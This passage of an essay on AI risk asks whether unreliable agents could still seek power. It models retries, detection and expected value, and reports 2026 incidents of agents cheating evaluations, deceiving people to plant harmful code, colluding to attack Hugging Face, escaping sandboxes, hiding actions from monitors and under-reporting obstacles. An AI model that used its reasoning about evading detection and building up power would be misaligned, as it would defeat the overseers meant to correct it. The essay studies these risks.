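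One of the paper's authors replied to RobertM in the comments and accepted part of the criticism. The author suggested calling the paper's subject "cross-sample error-consistency" and said the researchers had not studied other senses of coherence, such as how few errors a model makes or whether its errors within one transcript are related. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

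The revised paper and blog post use the term error-incoherence. The blog post now calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures rather than "evidence", and adds that the method can't measure hidden or open-ended goals with confidence. The paper still predicts that accidents are more likely than consistent pursuit of the wrong goal. The new term makes it easier to see how large an inference this is, because the method measures whether errors repeat, while the prediction is about what an agent is trying to do.

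### Long reasoning and hard questions

Several readers thought that even the result about length was unsurprising, because models reason for longer about harder questions and also make more mistakes on them. One commenter argued that there was no reason to expect deliberate misbehaviour to increase with difficulty too, so random mistakes were bound to make up a larger share of failures on harder questions.

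This objection is a little hasty, because a hard question can have a plausible wrong answer that a model gives every time. In that case, difficulty would raise bias. One has to measure whether mistakes on hard questions are scattered or uniform.

Hägele and colleagues also tried to control for difficulty. For each question, they divided a model's answers into those with more reasoning than its median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the one with more reasoning. They found the same pattern in SWE-bench when they divided runs by the number of actions. Since both groups contained the same questions, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this result.

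A correlation between longer reasoning and inconsistency doesn't show that the reasoning causes the inconsistency. A run may grow long because it has already gone wrong, and the same error may make its final answer less predictable. The questions may also contribute to the correlation. If a short chain of plausible reasoning can support only two of a question's four answers, while a long one can support all four, then answers reached through longer reasoning will vary more whatever model produces them.

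When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If length itself made errors inconsistent, one would expect error-incoherence to rise. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget may give models more chance to notice and correct a bad step, whereas a run that grows long by itself has often already run into difficulty. The result about length is therefore a useful warning about long runs, but it does not show whether the agents in those runs had lost their goal or were still trying to reach it.

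### Varied outcomes from a steady aim

The best defence of the inference came from David Johnston, in a comment replying to RobertM. He argues that a highly capable system with the wrong objective would know which action served that objective best and would take it every time, so its failures would be consistent. A system that picked a new objective at random for each run could fail inconsistently, but Johnston thinks a system with such an unstable objective would be liable to change it during a run as well, and would end up flailing. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against a highly capable system with a stable wrong goal.

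Johnston is probably right about a system that nearly always achieves what it attempts, but his argument is much weaker for the agents discussed here, which often fail. Suppose an agent tries in every run to obtain extra computing power. In one run it enters the wrong password, in another it picks a machine that is switched off, in a third it runs out of time, and occasionally it succeeds. Its outcomes vary a great deal, but an observer who expected it to seek computing power would be right every time.

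Even a perfect planner can have good reason to vary its actions. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, since the opponent can exploit any pattern. A player who does this wins some rounds and loses others while aiming to win all of them. A commenter on RobertM's post points out that such play would score as heavily incoherent on a measure based on variation, however good it was.

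RobertM argues that a deceptive system with a hidden aim could behave in a friendly way while researchers were measuring it, and make only the ordinary, scattered mistakes that any model makes. Its error-incoherence would be high until it had an opportunity it considered worth taking. The measurement would come out the same with or without the hidden aim, so it can't be evidence against one.

The paper's questions about AI risk are the most relevant to power-seeking. According to the power-seeking argument, avoiding disconnection is one of the goals to expect from planners in general. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about disconnection, it responded differently in nearly every sample. That is some evidence that the model had no settled view. However, a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it would do as an agent. The researchers measured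 variation by converting each open-ended answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, and answers can differ in those numbers while agreeing about what the model would do.

### Succeeding at something else

All these measures count a run as a failure when it doesn't achieve what someone else wanted. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, stress that a claim about reliability means little without evidence, stated conditions of use and a definition of failure. If a system detected that its reasoning lacked support and passed the question to a human, they would count that as a success, but a test that checks only final answers would record a failure. The same test would record a success for a correct answer based on invalid reasoning, which they would count as a failure of reasoning.

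The definition of failure matters even more when an agent pursues an objective other than the assigned task. If it achieves that objective, it has failed by the user's standard but may have planned extremely well. In the experiments on goal drift, for example, Qwen3-235B failed to follow its new instructions because it kept maximising profits.

METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Under its standard rule, METR counted attempts to cheat as failures and estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours.

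According to R&D World, METR also left those attempts out. That removed the data for several of the longest tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities.

The 270-hour figure calls for even more caution than most time horizons. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the longest tasks take a person about a day, so the estimate is far longer than any task METR tested. The estimate also partly measures how well the model can get round the test, and doing so may require little persistence.

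But treating every failure behind the 11.3-hour figure as a breakdown in planning would be a mistake in the other direction. To extract the expected answer, the model had to work out that the answer existed, that it would help and where to find it, and then retrieve it. This looks much more like planning than distraction. The model's objective is less clear. The model may have aimed for a high score regardless of the rules, or it may have misunderstood what they allowed. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat.

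Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps: how far a model departs from its training objective, and how far that objective departs from what the designers wanted. They worry that the second gap will account for most of the remaining error as models improve, because greater ability reduces the other sources of error without closing it. They believe their own tasks contained little of it, though, so their measurements are little help in estimating how common this kind of failure is.

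Failed runs can also share an aim that a success rate or an error-incoherence score does not reveal. Suppose a model fails a programming task ten times and its ten programs pass different tests, so its error-incoherence is high. If the model began every run by searching for the hidden answers, the records would show that it tried to do the same thing each time.

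## Whether the argument needs sustained pursuit or occasional success

A model may clearly aim to find hidden answers yet fail in all ten of its runs. Whether that model is a concern depends on what the power-seeking argument requires AI planners to achieve. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning sets no success rate, but the argument ends with the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, which AI systems would have to bring about.

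Carlsmith writes that humans could end up disempowered if power-seeking agents are capable enough, "and/or" if enough failures of this kind occur. The first possibility favours the sustained-pursuit reading, because a single very capable system would have to carry a plan through. If many smaller failures can add up instead, each agent might need to succeed only occasionally.

### The case for sustained pursuit

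The argument for requiring reliable pursuit over long tasks has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Disempowering humanity takes many steps, and later steps depend on earlier ones.
2. Whoever gains power must also keep it.
3. People respond to failed attempts, which makes later attempts harder.
4. Therefore, agents that succeed only occasionally will not disempower humanity.

Errors compound over a long chain of dependent steps. An agent with an even chance of completing each stage of a ten-stage plan will complete the whole plan about 0.1% of the time.

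That figure assumes only one try per stage. With three tries, the agent has an 87.5% chance of getting past each stage and a 26% chance of finishing the plan. With five tries, it finishes 73% of the time. An agent that fails half the time could therefore carry out a long plan more often than not, provided that failure only delays it.

The agent must also keep its progress when it fails, just as a student who fails one exam can often resit it and keep her other marks. If every failure sent the agent back to the beginning, three tries at the whole plan would raise its chance of success only from 0.1% to 0.3%.

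One agent doesn't have to complete every stage, either. Carlsmith's fifth premise is about power-seeking that scales "in aggregate", and he argues that many uncoordinated systems could together cause a catastrophe even if no single one did. He compares this to carbon emissions, where each emitter adds only a little to the harm.

Power may not add up automatically the way emissions do, though. If a hundred AI systems each steal some money for a different purpose, they do a lot of harm, but that doesn't give them joint control of anything. Some will waste the money, and others may compete with each other. Their gains would combine if the systems shared an objective or cooperated, or if the thefts left people too weak to recover. So Carlsmith's point about aggregates removes the need for any individual agent to be reliable, but something still has to make the gains accumulate.

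Keeping power is demanding because the disempowerment in the argument is permanent. An AI system with a 10% chance of losing its power each year would have about a 0.5% chance of still holding it after 50 years. But the risk would probably fall over time, since having power helps a system keep it. If the risk started at 10% and halved every year, the system would have an 81% chance of never losing its power.

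Most of the danger in that second case falls in the first two years, so an unreliable agent would mainly have to survive those years. It might also use a brief success to set up a more reliable system to take over the job.

Seeking power differs from most other tasks in the way the premise about opponents describes. A company that discovers an intruder will change its passwords and look for other intruders, whereas a hotel's website does not become harder to use because an agent entered the wrong date. If an agent's first attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failure halves the chance for the next attempt, the agent has just under a 10% chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited attempts.

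However, people can respond only to failures that they notice. Carlsmith expects that, other things equal, systems will make fewer mistakes that lead to detection as they get better at predicting the consequences of their actions, though he adds that people may also get better at detecting such mistakes. Agents can also learn from failures, especially if they share what they learn, so later attempts get harder only if defenders learn faster than the agents do.

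### The case for occasional success

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Mistakes do not remove an agent's motive for seeking power.
2. Many copies of an agent can repeat an attempt, so one of them may succeed even if each has a small chance.
3. Some gains are hard to reverse, so one success may be enough.
4. Therefore, agents that succeed only occasionally could disempower humanity.

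An agent that forgets things or enters the wrong dates can want power as much as a competent one. But if it knows that it usually fails, it has less reason to try. In his February 2025 essay, Carlsmith treats this decision as a choice between the agent's best plan for gaining power in unintended ways and its best alternative. The agent has to weigh the chance of success, what success would bring, how bad failure would be and how good the alternative is.

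His example is an employee considering stealing from her company by hacking its payment system. Suppose she rates getting away with it at 100, getting caught at zero and staying honest at 50. The theft is worth attempting only if she has more than a 50% chance of success. If she is about to lose her job anyway, she might rate staying honest at only 3, and then a 5% chance is enough.

Carlsmith observes that much of the classic literature on AI risk avoids this weighing-up. It concerns a superintelligent system with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. If such a system could take over very easily and in many ways, it would hardly have to consider failure, so even a modest benefit from power could be reason enough to seek it. Carlsmith also describes a version with many AI systems, each also highly likely to succeed.

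The classic argument's prediction about motives therefore depends partly on assuming that the agent is reliable. If an agent often fails, we have to look at the details of its options, as Carlsmith recommends. It may still try to gain power, either because it overestimates its chances or because it has little to lose.

### How far repetition helps

If each of 20 independent attempts has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is the simplest form of the argument from many copies, and it relies heavily on the attempts being independent.

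Suppose instead that an agent succeeds on half of its tries against one target in ten and never succeeds against the other nine. An attempt on a randomly chosen target still succeeds 5% of the time. But 20 tries at the same randomly chosen target succeed at least once only about 10% of the time, because the agent can't beat most targets however often it tries. Real agents probably resemble this case more than the first, since repeated runs of the same task tend to end the same way.

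The agent would do better to try 20 different targets once each, which would return its chance of at least one success to 64%. Repetition is therefore most useful to an agent that can use any of many targets, such as any poorly protected computer. It helps much less if the plan requires control of a particular government or company.

Repetition also depends on surviving failure. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and q the chance that a failure puts an end to all further attempts. The attempts continue until one succeeds, with probability p each time, or until one fails for good, with probability (1 − p)q. The chance of eventual success is the first of these as a share of the two together:

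p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose an agent succeeds on 5% of its attempts and can try again after a failure unless people stop it. If they stop it after every failure, its chance of eventually succeeding is 5%. If they stop it after half of its failures, the chance is about 10%, and if they stop it after one failure in 20, the chance is about 51%.

The value of q depends on whose attempts one counts. A developer that catches its own model seeking power can switch that model off, but not models that other people run. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The British government's AI Security Institute compared such models with the best closed ones on hacking tasks. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

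This suggests that shutting down one model would make its level of hacking ability unavailable for only a few months. The same attempt wouldn't necessarily resume after that, because the open model may have different objectives and defenders would have had time to repair the weaknesses the first model used.

The remaining premise is that some gains are hard to reverse. If a system copies itself to computers that its developer can't reach, or reveals a secret, people may never be able to undo it. But a gain can be permanent without being large. A copied model controls nothing unless it is running, which requires computing power and someone to pay for it. One success is enough only if it leads to further gains. Otherwise, the agent still has to complete the remaining stages of a longer plan.

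### A long attack on an undefended network

Simulated attacks on computer networks test how well agents carry out long plans with steps that depend on earlier ones. AISI built a 32-step simulation that starts with exploring a company's network and ends with controlling all of it. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unsuccessful attempts must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps across all its attempts.

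AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated network, which no model had managed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in three of ten. With samples this small, the rise from three to six could be partly luck, but the result on the second network suggests real improvement.

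In the simple step model, an agent that completes all 32 steps 30% of the time must get past each step 96.3% of the time, after any retries. To complete them 60% of the time, it must get past each step 98.4% of the time. The newer version may therefore have doubled its success rate by failing permanently on about 2% of steps instead of 4%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents plan only in short bursts, because even the unsuccessful attempts typically got more than halfway through a long attack. However, AISI had told the models to attack and given them access to the network, so the tests measured how well the models could carry out an assigned attack, not whether they would seek power for themselves.

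The conditions were also about as favourable to an unreliable agent as they could be. AISI's networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off security alerts, so q in the formula was zero. An agent with a 30% chance of success would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, but only a 30% chance if the first failure was final. Active defenders would probably also make each attempt less likely to succeed. AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

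The simulation ended once the agent controlled the network, so it provides no evidence about whether the agent could have kept control for a week while the company's staff tried to remove it.

### Unsanctioned actions during a security test

In July 2026, some agents in one of AISI's tests began to act against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

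In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and deceived people in the attempt. AISI had not told it to deceive anyone, and says the deception was a by-product of the agent's persistence in trying to complete its assigned exercise. The agent kept looking for new ways to reach its goal, which fits the premise that an instrumental motive can survive many failures.

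The most serious attempts all failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A human reviewer refused to accept the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI also admits that some attempts came close to succeeding, and that stopping them depended on people being careful, because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

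Those three days show why q is hard to estimate. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it tried to make its earlier activity look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A person had noticed suspicious code but had not realized that an AI agent was behind it and might try again. The failure became final only when AISI's security team traced the activity to its source.

The attempts were not independent either. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent, which also left messages and material that later agents found and used. The later agents could build on the earlier run without remembering it. A plan can therefore outlast any single run, so execution coherence within one run doesn't fully measure how long a plan can continue.

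AISI warns against reading too much into the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Because of a mistake in the set-up, some agents believed they couldn't complete the exercise without going beyond its limits, although others misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions had real effects. The figure of ten runs in 122 is therefore not an estimate of how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

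### The Hugging Face incident

A larger incident had happened at OpenAI earlier that month. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mostly covers 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. It meant to keep them isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faults in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible, so they looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

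The access they gained was a modest form of power, which they sought as a means to another end. As a group, they pursued it for days. Some agents coordinated the work and assigned tasks to others, and one of the main coordinators had taken over from an earlier agent with the same task. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run.

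Much of this progress relied on agents that were willing to fail. Some coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little time or budget left and persuaded them to try risky experiments for the group's benefit. Such an agent gives up little by failing, like the employee who is about to lose her job. In several cases, the experiment ruined the agent's run but gave the others useful information.

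A group of agents that share their results can be far more reliable than any of its members. Suppose 700 agents each have an independent 1% chance of solving a problem. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one will solve it and can then tell the rest. If the group faces ten such problems in a row, it has a 99% chance of solving them all, while a single agent working alone would have almost no chance.

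Real agents are far from independent because they share weaknesses and influence each other. When one of them found a way into Hugging Face's systems, hundreds dropped other work to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. The 700 participants were therefore part of one effort and can't be counted as independent attempts. If none of them could solve some necessary problem, having more of them wouldn't help.

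The group did not reach its overall goal during the period METR studied, and it never found the general method that the agents thought they needed for fooling the scorer into accepting answers to impossible tasks. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out answers that would probably have passed. They didn't rely on these answers because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents spent days trying to get round an obstacle that did not exist. They were still planning, since a planner's model of the world can be wrong.

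Their access to Hugging Face was also short-lived. The attack began early on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. The group could survive losing individual agents, but not so many at once. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, and activity fell sharply. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended together.

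METR could not follow everything that happened. OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July, which METR did not investigate, so the agents may have continued to make gains after losing access to Hugging Face. METR also had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable themselves, to analyse most of the records. It finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents under investigation and how much distracted them.

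### Gaining power and keeping it

METR had already separated these two abilities in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report assessed whether agents running on internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter post about the assessment, the agents lacked the strategic judgement and reliability to withstand a serious investigation.

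METR was judging what agents could do rather than counting actual cases. It let the companies withdraw silently and redact their own information, though it stands by its conclusions. The assessment period ended in mid-March, before the July incidents, and METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably more robust within months.

The July incidents broadly fit METR's distinction. Agents acted without permission, and at OpenAI they gained access that nobody had given them. But neither AISI nor METR documented agents that kept power for long against people who knew about them and were trying to take it away. Their reports are strong evidence that unreliable agents can achieve local successes, but much weaker evidence about disempowerment, which would require agents to hold on to those successes and build on them.

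### How reliable an agent needs to be

The reliability an agent needs depends on how long its plan is, whether it can retry after a failure, and what happens if somebody notices. The table below shows the chance of completing plans of different lengths, assuming the agent can retry each stage until it succeeds or a failure ends the whole plan.

| Share of failures that end the plan | 1 stage, 50% success per try | 10 stages, 50% per try | 10 stages, 90% per try | 100 stages, 90% per try |
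|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 61% | 95% | 57% |
| 50% | 67% | 1.7% | 58% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 50% | 0.1% | 35% | 0.003% |

An agent that succeeds on half of its tries would be a serious threat with a ten-stage plan if people rarely stopped it, but it would have almost no chance if every failure ended the plan. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tries could complete a 100-stage plan more often than not if people rarely stopped it, but it would almost always fail if half of its failures ended the plan.

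The chance of being noticed also affects whether an agent tries at all. If people will shut it down when it fails, an agent that aims to keep running has a reason to wait until its chances improve. If its run is about to end anyway, the threat of shutdown may make no difference.

The occasional-competence reading therefore fits short plans that an agent can retry undetected, such as getting into one of many poorly protected computers. A long plan against alert opponents requires something much closer to sustained pursuit. Permanent disempowerment probably requires a long plan of this kind, unless people already depend on AI systems so much that they can't respond. But the argument does not need any one agent to be reliable over the whole plan. A changing group of unreliable agents would be enough if it could preserve its progress, replace members that fail and keep working towards the same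 end.

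## How unreliability affects each later premise

An APS system must have advanced capabilities, so it can't fail at everything, but it could still fail at many long tasks, or do brilliant work in one run and produce nonsense in the next. For each premise, the useful comparison is between such an unreliable system and one with the same skills that rarely fails.

### Incentives to build and deploy

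Carlsmith doubts Incentives mainly because planning might not be very useful, so collections of narrow systems could do the same work without it. Frequent failure strengthens this doubt because it makes a planning agent less valuable.

How much unreliability reduces an agent's value to a company depends on what it costs to check the agent's work and try again. For example, a company might pay a person $100 to do a task that an agent attempts for $2 and gets right half the time. If an employee spends $10 worth of time checking each attempt, and the company keeps trying until one passes, each finished task costs $24 on average. If the agent succeeds only one time in ten, the average is $120, and hiring the person is cheaper. But if a program can check the results for free, even that agent costs only $20 per task on average.

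Retrying helps less when repeated runs of a task tend to end the same way. In the extreme case, the agent always completes half of the company's tasks and never completes the others. The company can then try the agent once on each task and pass the failures to a person, at an average cost of $62 per task, which still saves 38%.

Mistakes that nobody notices can cancel more of the benefit. A 1% chance of an unnoticed mistake that costs $10,000 adds $100 to the average cost of a task. Carlsmith thinks planning is especially valuable in complex, unfamiliar situations that leave little room for trial and error. Unreliability does the most damage in those situations because a company often can't just try again.

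This also gives developers a strong commercial reason to make agents more reliable. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that operates desktop software and costs half as much as its predecessor. On OpenAI's set of prompts that tend to cause errors, the error rate at a low reasoning setting fell from 53.6% to 16.7%. The model still fails about half the tasks in a test of coding agents. OpenAI released it anyway, and gives copying invoice details into accounting software as an example of suitable work. The company evidently expects customers to pay for an agent that fails at hard tasks as long as they have easier ones to give it.

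Frequent failure makes the Incentives premise somewhat less likely to be true, but probably not for long. The premise covers incentives to build planning systems as well as to deploy them, and developers have good reason to build better agents when the ones on the market are mediocre.

### The difficulty of alignment

An agent that visibly fails all the time isn't attractive to deploy, so Alignment Difficulty is mostly about agents that do well in testing and fail later, or fail in ways that testers don't recognise.

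Unreliability makes it harder for an agent to deceive its testers. An agent with a bad objective may need to behave well throughout testing to hide that objective. If it has a 2% chance of giving itself away in each test, it will get through 200 tests undetected less than 2% of the time, compared with about 98% of the time if the chance is 0.01%. When an agent gives itself away, developers can study the problem and try to correct it. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems with power-seeking before deployment, unless the system actively and successfully deceives people.

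However, people have to be able to tell a slip from an ordinary accident. If an agent fails by accident in 20% of its runs and deliberately does something harmful in another 1%, 1,000 runs would include about 200 accidents and ten deliberate harms. The number of accidents typically varies by about 13 in either direction by chance, so ten extra failures would not stand out. If the agent failed by accident in only 0.1% of runs, a developer would expect one failure and see about 11. Reading the records of failed runs would help a great deal, but a developer with 200 accidents to explain may not read them all closely.

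OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models more often leave out obstacles they met when they describe their work, according to the models' safety report, as covered in the Argentine news report *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (Infobae, 2026). This behaviour is hard to classify, since a model might do it because it summarises badly or because it is trying to look successful. OpenAI says it is investigating the cause.

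The premise requires a safe system never to seek power in the situations it meets, which could be harder to verify for an agent that plans rarely than for one that plans often. If an agent makes a serious plan to gain power in one run out of 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 tests will reveal no such plan. In a million runs after deployment, it would make about 100 of them.

Improving reliability won't necessarily correct a bad objective. Training that helps an agent keep track of its work and recover from mistakes will also help it pursue a hidden aim. Carlsmith warns that when more capable systems stop misbehaving visibly, people may conclude that the earlier problems came from a lack of intelligence rather than bad objectives.

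Unreliability probably makes Alignment Difficulty a little less likely, because deceiving testers takes consistency. But it could make the premise more likely for an agent whose bad behaviour is rare and looks like its ordinary mistakes.

### When an attempt is worth making

Whether deployed agents try to gain power, as Power-Seeking requires, depends partly on their incentives. In his February 2025 essay, Carlsmith names four attitudes that affect an agent's choice between its best plan for gaining power and its best alternative:

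- Satisfaction: how good the agent finds the best alternative.
- Ambition: how much it values the power it would have if it succeeded.
- Inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
- Failure aversion: how much it dislikes trying and failing.

The employee who considers stealing from her company illustrates all four. Her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her job. Success would bring her about $10 million, but she would have to spend it in another country under a false name, which limits her ambition. She may also be reluctant to lie and steal, and afraid of the police.

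Her decision also depends on how likely she thinks she is to succeed. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists this as a separate factor and assumes that an AI system weighs outcomes roughly by their probabilities. On that assumption, we can calculate how likely success must be before an attempt is worthwhile. Let N be the value to the agent of not trying, F the value of failing, and S the value of succeeding, after subtracting for anything it dislikes doing along the way. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. As long as S is greater than F, this is more than N when p is greater than

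p* = (N − F) / (S − F).

The threshold p* measures how far the alternative lies along the scale from failure to success.

For example, suppose an agent has to finish a large calculation by a deadline. It can deliver a partial answer using the computers it is allowed to use, or it can try to complete the calculation by breaking into another computer for extra processing power. It values a partial answer at 70, a complete answer at 100, and being stopped halfway by its developer at 10. The threshold is (70 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 67%. The table shows how the threshold changes with the agent's situation.

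| Situation | N | F | S | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 70 | 10 | 100 | 67% |
| The agent strongly dislikes breaking in | 70 | 10 | 75 | 92% |
| Failure costs the agent only a little time | 70 | 65 | 100 | 14% |
| The permitted computers are nearly useless | 20 | 10 | 100 | 11% |

Unreliability deters an agent only if the agent knows about it. In the original case, an agent that knows it would succeed 30% of the time won't try, because an attempt would be worth only 37 on average. If the same agent wrongly put its chances at 80%, it would expect an attempt to be worth 82 and would go ahead, though it would still fail 70% of the time.

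The 2024 essay assumes that the AI's estimate of its chances is reasonably accurate, though it allows that one could drop this assumption. Current agents' estimates aren't always accurate, since some agents can't reliably tell their failures from their successes. Even estimates that are right on average can lead to attempts if they vary. Suppose the agent's estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. About 0.7% of them will exceed the 67% threshold, so in 10,000 such situations the agent will make about 70 attempts. Its underestimates don't offset these attempts, because an agent that is too pessimistic does nothing.

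Unreliability can also lower the threshold. An agent that often fails at honest work gains less from it, so it has less to lose by breaking the rules. In the last row of the table, even the accurate agent with a 30% chance would try. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a similar position, because faults in the test had made many of their tasks impossible. An unreliable agent is safer only if its weakness reduces its chance of gaining power by more than it lowers the threshold.

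Inhibitions restrain an unreliable agent more effectively than a reliable one, because it has fewer workable routes to power. Carlsmith points out that a system with many easy routes can probably find one that involves nothing it is reluctant to do. If a system has only one workable route, and that route involves lying to its developer, even a modest dislike of lying may be enough to stop it.

Developers can influence most of these numbers. They can reduce an agent's chance of success with better security, make failure worse for it by catching it reliably, and give it better options within the rules. Carlsmith compares this to preventing crime, which societies do partly by making theft difficult and partly by teaching children that it's wrong. These precautions don't have to be perfect to discourage an agent that already doubts it will succeed.

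The premise also requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. If each successful attempt did $10 million of damage, it would take 100,000 successes to do that much. Agents that succeed 5% of the time would need two million attempts, and people would surely respond long before then. A few very damaging attempts are a more plausible way to reach a trillion dollars, and they could do so even if they failed. An agent that tried to copy itself to thousands of hospital computers could crash them all without getting a copy to run on any.

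On balance, unreliability makes Power-Seeking less likely, mainly because it limits the scale of what agents achieve. This effect should be smaller for agents that overestimate their chances of success.

### Failures as warnings

People can also learn from failed attempts that something is wrong. Carlsmith uses the term "warning shot" for cases where people notice and correct power-seeking in a system that is still fairly weak. Unreliable agents should produce many of these. An agent that succeeds on 5% of its attempts will fail an average of 19 times before its first success, if it can keep trying. If people notice half of those failures, they will get nine or ten warnings on average. If the agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts, they will usually get none.

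Warnings can lead to more than correcting one system. Carlsmith mentions product recalls, new laws, international agreements and even large-scale bans that would have seemed impossible before a frightening failure. Nuclear accidents, for example, contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States.

Carlsmith also gives reasons why warnings may not be enough. People can recognise a problem without solving it. For example, if they train a system by penalising lies, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. Warnings may also stop while the problem remains if more capable systems get caught less often. Some developers may carry on because they think the risk is small or the profit is worth it, which puts pressure on their more careful competitors. He notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach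 a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse.

Carlsmith gives early warnings as a reason to doubt Power-Seeking. Counting them against Disempowerment as well would count their effect twice. Disempowerment assumes that power-seeking has already done more than a trillion dollars of damage, so any earlier warnings failed to prevent it. However, the damage itself might provoke a much stronger response.

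Unreliability also makes disempowerment less likely because people come to depend on AI more slowly. A company that has to check everything its agents do will keep employees who understand the work and could take it over, but it would have less reason to keep them if the agents never seemed to fail.

### How developers responded in 2026

The incidents of 2026 are an early test of whether warnings work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. This was an expensive response to a warning, made before any catastrophe.

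It did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, for 11 days from 20 September. It used teams of agents to test its defences, and the company said they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

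OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, said in October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

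That exploit is particularly worrying because an agent that must take many steps is usually easier to catch. Even a monitor that catches each harmful action only 20% of the time has a 99% chance of catching at least one of 20, if its misses are independent. A flaw that hides hundreds of actions at once removes this advantage.

Late in September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks during internal tests. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. On either account, testers caught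 a serious problem before deployment, and OpenAI gave up releasing a model that people had expected to be much better at working without human help. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of Alignment Difficulty, in which testing reveals little and developers deploy anyway.

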